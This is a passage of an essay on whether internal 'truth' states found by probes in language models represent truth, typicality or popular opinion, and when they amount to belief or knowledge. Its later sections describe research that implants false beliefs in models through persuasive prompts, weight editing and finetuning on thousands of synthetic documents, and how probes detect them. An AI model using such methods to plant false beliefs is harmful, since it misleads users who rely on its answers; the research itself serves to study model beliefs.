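Adding $\theta_{\perp}$ does not change that probe's prediction, which meets Harding's second requirement for a single probe. Since surprisal may also have several copies, one should repeat the subtraction for several surprisal probes, then restore the vector to its original length.

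If the corrected vector still changed the answers in the pattern expected for truth, surprisal would be a poor explanation. If it no longer did, the result would be as ambiguous as a conditional gain of zero, because the subtraction might have removed the signal the model uses to judge truth.

### False, or false or odd?

Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, one edits the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun and checks whether the judgment improves.

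Suppose a model labels "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" FALSE, and some internal state is active both for this sentence and for false ones. If the state represents falsehood, it is inaccurate for this sentence. But it might accurately represent oddness, with the mistake happening later, when the model treats odd text as false. Pushing the state towards its value for true sentences would improve the answer in either case, so the improvement can't show which one the state represents.

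Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Covariance II* explains how it arises from what Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. Cats cause the symbol for "cat", but so do some other animals seen in bad light. On this theory, the symbol would mean "cat or cat-like animal in bad light", so using it for such an animal would not be a mistake. Likewise, if false sentences and odd ones both activate a state, its content would be "false or odd", so its activation on an odd but true sentence would not be a misrepresentation.

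The problem can arise without any mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a question about what kind of animal is named Fido can make someone think of dogs, but the question is not part of what "dog" means. Similarly, a request to list popular myths might activate a model's state for falsehood before any false claim appears in the text.

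Fred Dretske argues in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation" that a state's content depends on its function. As Feser (2010) explains, a faulty doorbell that rings by itself still means that someone is at the door, because its function is to signal that. Dretske looked for natural functions that no designer had assigned, and used the example of marine bacteria with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria downwards, away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. A bar magnet held nearby can guide them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die.

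It is unclear whether the magnets then misrepresent where the safe water is or correctly represent the local magnetic field. Dretske saw this difficulty. A truth probe raises the same question, with typicality in place of the magnetic field and truth in place of safe water. A model receives only text, and typicality is the property of text that usually indicates truth.

### Does training for prediction favour typicality?

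Teleosemantics develops Dretske's idea by tying a signal's meaning to what its users do with it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means "leopard" because running into a tree is the right response to a leopard. It doesn't mean "spotted shape", even if a spotted shape made the caller give the alarm.

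In a language model, the later layers use the signal, and training adjusts them to predict the next token. Suppose a state causes them to raise the probability of the kind of text that follows a falsehood, such as a correction. That response succeeds when a correction follows. The state's content would then be that the sentence will be treated as false in the text that follows, which is different from the sentence being false.

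If 90% of writers repeat a misconception and 10% correct it, a model that assigns probability 0.9 to a correction has an average loss of 2.08 nats when predicting whether one follows, while a model that assigns it 0.1 has a loss of 0.33. Training therefore favours predicting what writers do, even when they are wrong. The model could also represent the truth, but that would not reduce its loss in this example.

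This argument doesn't show that the state represents typicality either, because training for prediction seems to favour representing a third property, what the writer of a text accepts. Someone who wrote the odd sentence about Jennifer Aniston would probably go on to treat it as true, so a state that led the model to predict a correction after every odd sentence would make its predictions worse.

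Those who think the model represents truth can reply that predicting what people write often requires tracking the facts. The sum 4,817 + 2,396 may not appear in the training text, but a careful writer will answer 7,213, and a model can predict this reliably only by doing the arithmetic. Ravfogel and colleagues add that separating true statements from false ones helps predict later text if true statements tend to occur together.

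The reply is convincing where writers are reliable and their mistakes are scattered, as in arithmetic, but weak for popular misconceptions. One could test this by putting the same misconception in a medical textbook and in a chain letter. A state that represents truth should respond the same way in both, while a state that represents what the writer accepts should respond differently.

### What explains the model's success?

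According to Harding's summary of the theory in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a state represents a property if it correlates with that property and the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has stabilised. The researcher therefore has to ask which of a state's correlations explains the system's success.

When a model is trained only to predict text, an internal state's correlation with what writers accept may explain more of the model's success than its correlation with truth. That could change if developers then reward the model for correct answers. If the state followed popular opinion, the model would lose reward on every misconception the graders recognised, so the state's correlation with truth would explain more of the model's success. The same direction in activation space might therefore represent different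 things before and after this training.

Harding notes that it is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as stabilising a task. This matters for Marks and Tegmark's experiment because their prompts used labelled examples to set up the task of judging truth. If it doesn't count, the steering effects show that the model can use the state to label statements, but the state's content would still depend on its role in the tasks the model was trained for.

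### Which response depends on the other?

Fodor wanted a theory that didn't rely on functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published his asymmetric dependence theory in 1987 and refined it in 1990. *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), a blog post, illustrates it with a person who mistakes shrews for mice. If mice didn't cause "mouse" thoughts, shrews wouldn't either. But if shrews stopped causing them, mice still would. The thought is therefore about mice. For a model, the corresponding claims would be:

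- If false statements didn't activate the state, odd true statements wouldn't either.
- If odd true statements didn't activate the state, false statements still would.

If both are true, the state means "false". One could test the second claim by training a copy of the model until odd truths no longer activated the state, then checking whether ordinary-sounding falsehoods still did. The extra training could also damage the model's ability to detect falsehoods, so the results might depend on how it broke the link between oddness and the state. Servedio and colleagues' matched statements give the second claim some support, because their probe detected falsehoods that were no more surprising than truths. But they didn't test whether the model used the information the probe detected.

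In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language, we can't use the theory to show that the model's activations represent falsehood rather than oddness. Both affect the activations through the same mismatch, so removing the effect of one would also remove the effect of the other.

Theories of this kind also cannot easily account for consistent mistakes. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that if there are no colours, our colour experiences misrepresent objects in the same way every time, and that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan cannot easily allow for this. The same difficulty arises for a model that accepts every popular misconception. We would like to say that the model is wrong, but because its state tracks popular opinion perfectly, a tracking theory may count that state as a correct representation of popular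 opinion. *Representation in large language models* also points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still make a system successful at a task, and does not include misrepresentation among its own criteria.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any of these theories works. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says that neither informational nor teleological theories can pick out content as precisely as people usually assume. Harding also allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties the activations represent if the two are so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can change one without the other. That seems right for the artificial language. In larger models, negated statements separate truth from typicality, so researchers can at least test whether an edit changes a model's truth judgments without changing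 the results of its surprisal probes.

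## When does such a representation amount to belief or knowledge?

Suppose a state inside a language model carries information about truth, and the model uses it to judge statements. Believing something usually involves more than that. Someone who believes that Paris is in France also rejects the claim that it is in Germany, and looks for the Eiffel Tower in France. Herrmann and Levinstein turned expectations like these into four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The better a state meets these standards, the more useful they think it is to call it a belief.

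### Why not offer the model a bet?

Decision theorists measure beliefs through choices. If a person would rather receive a dollar if it rains tomorrow than a dollar if it snows, they presumably think rain is more likely. Representation theorems generalise this idea by showing that if someone's preferences over enough such options follow certain rules, one can derive how probable they consider each event and how much they value each outcome.

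To get a number directly, one can pay people according to the Brier score. A person announces a probability $x$ for a claim and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If the person's actual degree of belief is $p$, the expected payment is

$$E(x) = p\left[1-(1-x)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-x^2\right], \qquad \frac{dE}{dx} = 2(p-x)$$

The expected payment is highest at $x = p$, so people earn the most on average by announcing their actual confidence. Someone who is 70% confident can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and 70 cents from claiming to be certain.

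Herrmann and Levinstein argue that these methods don't carry over to language models. A model can't receive the money, may have no preferences, and does little except output probabilities for tokens. (The last point applies less to models now used as agents.) But researchers can read every activation, change one and rerun the model, and reset its memory between trials, none of which they can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model.

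### Four standards, and whether typicality meets them

**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them have to be true. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that to interpret a speaker of an unknown language, one has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test.

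Accuracy can't identify beliefs by itself, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with accepted opinion. Truth often coincides with typicality too. Surprisal alone separated true from false almost perfectly among Marks and Tegmark's affirmative city statements, so a state that tracked only typicality would count as accurate there.

**Coherence** requires the representation to be logically consistent and unaffected by differences in wording. A model that believes a statement should disbelieve its negation, and it should believe "A and B" to the same degree as "B and A". Without this consistency, we couldn't say which of several conflicting measurements was the belief. But coherence is also too weak by itself. A representation that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would meet the standard, because those statements are roughly consistent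 with one another.

Typicality does badly here. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are both fairly expected text, so a typicality state would rate both highly. It also conflicts with the rules of probability for "or":

$$P(A \text{ or } B) \geq P(A), \qquad p(\text{"A or B"}) \leq p(\text{"A"})$$

The degree of belief in "A or B" is at least as high as the degree of belief in A, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. But the text "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" can't have a higher total probability than "Paris is in France", because the longer text starts with the shorter one.

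**Uniformity** requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons. If researchers had to look in a different place for each subject, they could not discover what a model believes about a new one. A typicality state could meet this standard very well, because a language model has to predict text about every subject.

**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation in the way an agent relies on beliefs. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make it choose the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments provide some evidence of use, but we don't understand models well enough to test for use across many tasks.

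A model uses typicality to predict text, so a representation's influence on the output isn't enough to make it a belief or knowledge. Beliefs guide action in combination with goals, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. One could test for this by editing a model's state for "the key is in the cellar" towards truth, then asking where the key is under two instructions, to be honest and to mislead. If the state is a belief, the honest answer should move towards "cellar" and the misleading answer away from it. If the edit only makes "cellar" more expected, both answers should move towards it.

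Together, the standards rule out a representation that tracks only how typical a statement is, mainly because it would fail the coherence standard. A representation that tracks what most people accept could still meet them, since it could be accurate on settled questions, roughly consistent, uniform across subjects and useful for predicting what people write.

### How a premise changes a truth probe's score

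Coherent beliefs should also respond to evidence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether a probe's score for a hypothesis changes appropriately when the prompt adds a premise and labels it correct or incorrect. Some items described a picture that the model could not see, with the premise "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". Others used school science questions, with premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere".

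They expected a supporting premise to raise the probability of the hypothesis, but not when the premise was denied. They expected random characters or an unrelated premise to have almost no effect. The table gives results for logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b, at the layer with the best accuracy. The middle columns show average probabilities for hypotheses that follow from the premise, except for the column without a premise, which averages over all hypotheses. The last two columns compare the effect of irrelevant text with that of the real premise, where 1 means an equally large change.

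| Items and probe training | Accuracy | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | Random characters | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
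| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The probes respond to premises in the right direction, even when their training data contained none. But in that case, random characters moved the score about as much as the real premise did, and a belief about daylight in New York shouldn't depend on random characters.

The picture items show a more specific failure. Denying that children are playing in water should not make it more likely that the children are wet, yet the score rose from 0.50 to 0.71. On science questions, a model might reasonably ignore a denial because it has already learned that the premise is true, but it has no such information about a picture it can't see. Schouten and colleagues connect the result to a known flaw in the picture dataset: its labels can be partly predicted from the hypothesis alone. Word association would have the same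 effect, since a denied sentence about water still makes "wet" more expected.

Schouten and colleagues also changed the activations directly in Llama2-13b. They moved an affirmed premise towards falsity along a probe's direction and measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Entailed hypotheses became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones became more probable. One would expect this if the model draws inferences from its beliefs. However, they edited the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, so part of the effect may be equivalent to replacing that word with "incorrect".

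In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on simple statements were coherent across logical forms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" on three of the six topics. A probe that just averaged the typicality of the two halves could also do well on both tests, because it would correctly rank statements with two true halves highest among the "and" statements and those with two false halves lowest among the "or" statements. A harder test would mix the two forms and give every statement one true and one false half, so that only the word "and" or "or" determined whether it was true and averaging the halves would not help.

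### How uniform truth directions are

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined uniformity by training linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included statements about cities, sums with one to three operations, and statements about how many cities in a list were in a given country. The city tasks draw on the same facts, so the harder ones require more steps rather than more knowledge.

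In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on simple city statements was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction, which reverses under negation, explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with 10% for the general direction. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. A probe can therefore find association at one layer and something closer to truth a few layers later in the same model.

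This complicates another of Bao and colleagues' findings, that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting a topic as passed if the AUC exceeded 0.5. The probes passed on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But Bao and colleagues probed the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, so probes at a later layer might have passed on more topics. Passing is also weak evidence of belief, because an AUC just above 0.5 is barely better than chance.

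The best evidence for uniformity comes from arithmetic. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on three sets of city statements, one of which was negated. Its AUC on the negated set must have been at least 0.86, even if it scored 1 on the other two. Surprisal could explain transfer from wrong sums to wrong countries, since a competent model assigns low probability to both. But surprisal should rank negated statements in the opposite order.

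Transfer fails when statements require more steps. A probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so we can't tell how often the models could solve the harder items.

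Instructions also affect truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the directions for simple city facts became nearly perpendicular to the originals. Ying and colleagues showed that angles can be misleading, but the old probes also became much less accurate at some layers. However, instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to city facts. Perhaps a model fully evaluates a statement only when the prompt calls for it.

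A probe trained on simple statements can help identify a model's correct answers, but only to a limited extent. Bao and colleagues applied such a probe to 20 sampled answers per trivia question. It accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% of all answers. It must therefore have kept about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

### What believing consists in

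The four standards assume that a belief is something inside the model that a probe can find, and not every philosopher accepts this. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel defends dispositionalism, the view that believing is a pattern of tendencies to act, think and feel. He contrasts it with representationalism, the view that believing requires an internal representation with the right content and causal role. A third view, interpretationism, holds that what a system believes depends on which beliefs best make sense of its behaviour. Its best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system counts as a believer if attributing beliefs and desires to it reliably predicts what it does.

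| Theory | What it takes to believe that Paris is in France | What a truth probe contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An internal state has this content and plays the role of a belief | A candidate for the state |
| Dispositionalism | The system tends to act, reason and perhaps feel accordingly | A prediction about those tendencies |
| Interpretationism | Attributing the belief is part of the best account of behaviour | At most a clue to what the system will do |

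The theories can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model tracks truth in a different way for each subject, and no single probe works for all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has no single belief-like representation, though in some sense it still has beliefs. A dispositionalist need not care how the model stores its information if it reliably asserts that Paris is in France, plans trips accordingly and corrects people who deny it. Schwitzgebel objects that representationalism assumes too much about how a mind is built.

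Interpretationism needs its own surprisal baseline. Attributing beliefs to a model should predict its choices better than assuming that it will output the most typical text. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single set of underlying beliefs could predict a model's outputs in different decision problems. This worked well for highly capable models but not for early ones. All the decisions were one-off. The paper also acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

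In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes active judgements from standing beliefs, which persist even when the believer isn't thinking about them. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, Chalmers locates active judgements in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. A truth probe reads activations, so it could detect only the judgement a model makes while processing a particular text.

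Chalmers also distinguishes concepts from propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it may be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a state that tracks only how closely "Paris" is associated with "France" doesn't determine which proposition about them is represented. Even a state that represents a whole proposition might not be a belief, because a system can also want something to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument. Schouten and colleagues' probes may detect supposition. After instruction training, probes of OLMo-7B's later layers were more sensitive to whether the text called a premise correct. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

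### Doubts about belief in language models

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, objects to applying the word "belief" to a bare language model, which only outputs token probabilities until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. Shanahan considers belief inseparable from behaviour, so the word becomes more appropriate as the system around the model becomes more sophisticated. This objection applies fully to Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, in which the models only read sentences, but less to a system that acts on what it reads.

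In earlier work, Shanahan argued that a bare model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth in some domains because doing so was useful. Their reply establishes only that a text predictor could track the truth.

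Belief may also require consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) divides dispositionalism into narrow versions, which count only tendencies such as acting in certain ways, and wide versions, which also count tendencies to have certain experiences. It argues that language agents, programs that combine a language model with memory and planning, can have beliefs on almost all the theories it considers. But if a wide version is right and these systems have no experiences, they have no beliefs in the full sense, and no probe result could change that. Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute by speaking of generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. A claim about generalised attitudes is easier to defend, but much weaker than what most readers take "the model believes it" to mean.

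### From belief to knowledge

Knowledge requires truth as well as belief, and most philosophers add a condition that excludes luck. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translated five philosophical definitions into conditions on a language model:

| Definition | When a model knows a statement |
|---|---|
| True belief | It is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything it implies, and believes nothing that contradicts it |
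| Justified true belief | It is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for the belief |
| Virtue | It is true, and the model believes it only because of a concern for truth |
| Successful prediction | The model probably believes it and its relevant consequences, and these are true |
| Knowledge as basic | It belongs to the model's store of known statements, with no further analysis |

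They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Most respondents in both groups agreed with the virtue definition (62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists). Asked whether language models currently know things, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. The computer scientists were split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no.

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the true-belief definition. It does know this under justified true belief, because it could explain its answer step by step,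 and under successful prediction, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right. The true-belief definition seems too strict here, since many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a generalisation with exceptions.

The step-by-step explanation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it's easy to construct a justification unrelated to how a model reached its decision. A justification should explain why the model holds the belief, so one would need to check that changing the reasons changes the answer.

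Word association can produce a right answer without knowledge. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" only because "Paris" is the city most strongly associated with "France". The answer is true, and the model may be very confident, but the same method gives "Sydney" for Australia. Philosophers call a belief safe if the believer could not easily have gone wrong by the same method, and the model's answer isn't safe if the relevant method covers capitals in general. Fierro and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden from view, so the belief is true by luck.

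Some associations arguably amount to knowledge. People learn most facts from what others say, and a model that relies on frequent statements is in a sense relying on testimony. Where nearly all writers are right, as with the location of Paris, this method rarely fails, so a philosopher who cares only about reliability might call the result knowledge. But that verdict depends on describing the method narrowly, as "repeat what most writers state about this city". The broader method of naming the most strongly associated city is not reliable.

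Researchers can look for the difference by removing parts of the question. Fierro and colleagues cite a study by Biran and colleagues that discarded facts a model could still predict without a critical part of the input. If a model answers "Paris" to a prompt that mentions France but not capitals, its right answer to the full question is weak evidence that it used the word "capital". Answering "Paris" to the shorter prompt doesn't prove the model is ignorant of the capital, though, since someone who knows it might make the same guess.

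### Facts implanted by training

In all these examples, researchers have to guess what a model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, instead tried to give models particular false beliefs and tested how deep those beliefs went. They used 24 claims in four categories: egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law; subtle technical errors; false but conceivable events from before the end of the model's training data; and events from after it.

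Researchers implanted one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by three methods. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The second, AlphaEdit, alters the weights that link a subject to a fact. The third was synthetic document finetuning. Another model wrote articles, textbook passages and similar documents that presented the claim as established fact, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

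The behavioural tests went beyond direct questions about the claim. For example, the researchers trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the implanted claims in such tasks, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

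The two successful methods gave different results when the models were challenged directly. Prompted models often abandoned the claim when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it for four turns. Document-trained models usually kept it, though they abandoned some egregious claims. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference; one model considered the usual advice to bake at 350°F and still chose 450°F.

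Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted a false claim as implanted only if the probe classified it as true and the corresponding true claim as false. By this measure, prompting and document training both implanted most claims that weren't egregious. The probe therefore gave similar results for claims that models defended and claims that they gave up under pressure.

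They also used a stricter probe, trained to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims they had not implanted, and trained the probe on all but one of the 60 subjects at a time. It caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

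Typicality explains a good deal of this pattern. Training a model on thousands of documents that assert a claim, or stating the claim in the prompt, makes it less surprising to the model, so a probe that detected only surprisal would also switch from "false" to "true". The strict probe detected the least plausible claims most reliably. When Slocum and colleagues analysed one such probe, they found that it partly used features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. They note that the synthetic documents contain unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may detect how the model learned a claim rather than whether it disbelieves it. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model on equally many documents that repeat the claim only to deny it. The claim's wording would become familiar, but the model should not come to believe it.

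Typicality is a less convincing explanation of the behaviour. Oven code and maintenance budgets don't repeat the claim's wording, and defending the claim in a debate takes more than familiarity with it. On the four standards, the document-trained models do well on coherence, because the claim affects their answers to related questions. They do fairly well on uniformity, because a probe trained on other subjects classifies the claim as it does accepted facts. They provide evidence that the model uses what it learned, but not that it uses the state the probe reads, since Slocum and colleagues measured behaviour and activations separately. The claims are false, but this doesn't violate the accuracy standard, which concerns questions the model should get right. It is also an advantage, because what a model believes and what is true coincide in most datasets, whereas here a probe that follows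 the model's beliefs should disagree with the facts.

Gravity is the hardest case to classify. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) describes in-between cases, in which it isn't quite right to say that someone has a belief or that they lack it. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) gives the example of a person who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts otherwise. A dispositionalist can likewise say that the gravity model has some of a believer's tendencies and lacks others. A representationalist would have to say which internal state is the belief and why it doesn't affect the criticism.

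In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to combine the flexibility of prompting with the depth of document training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in a special tag, then put new false facts in the tag. They measured how often the model acted on a new fact without citing the tag as its source. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model still abandoned the new facts under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

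Sutradhar and Roger translated the activations in the middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. When the models read tagged falsehoods, these words appeared much more strongly in the original model than in the newly trained one, where they were about as strong as for true facts. This method doesn't learn from truth labels, so it can't pick up typicality from them as a probe can. But the words might also appear only weakly in a model that merely supposed the falsehood was true, without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded one version of the model for not citing the tag. This meant training it on their own measure of belief, which they found made the measure harder to trust.

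None of the implanted falsehoods could count as knowledge, but the 20 implanted truths are less clear. Suppose a model believes one of them as firmly as its other beliefs. The belief would pass Fierro and colleagues' test for justified true belief if it could be traced to a training document that unambiguously states the fact, and thousands of documents do. But it fails the safety condition, because the researchers could have implanted a false alternative by the same method, and the model might have believed it just as firmly. The virtue definition would also require the model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing this with another linear probe, which would need its own baselines.
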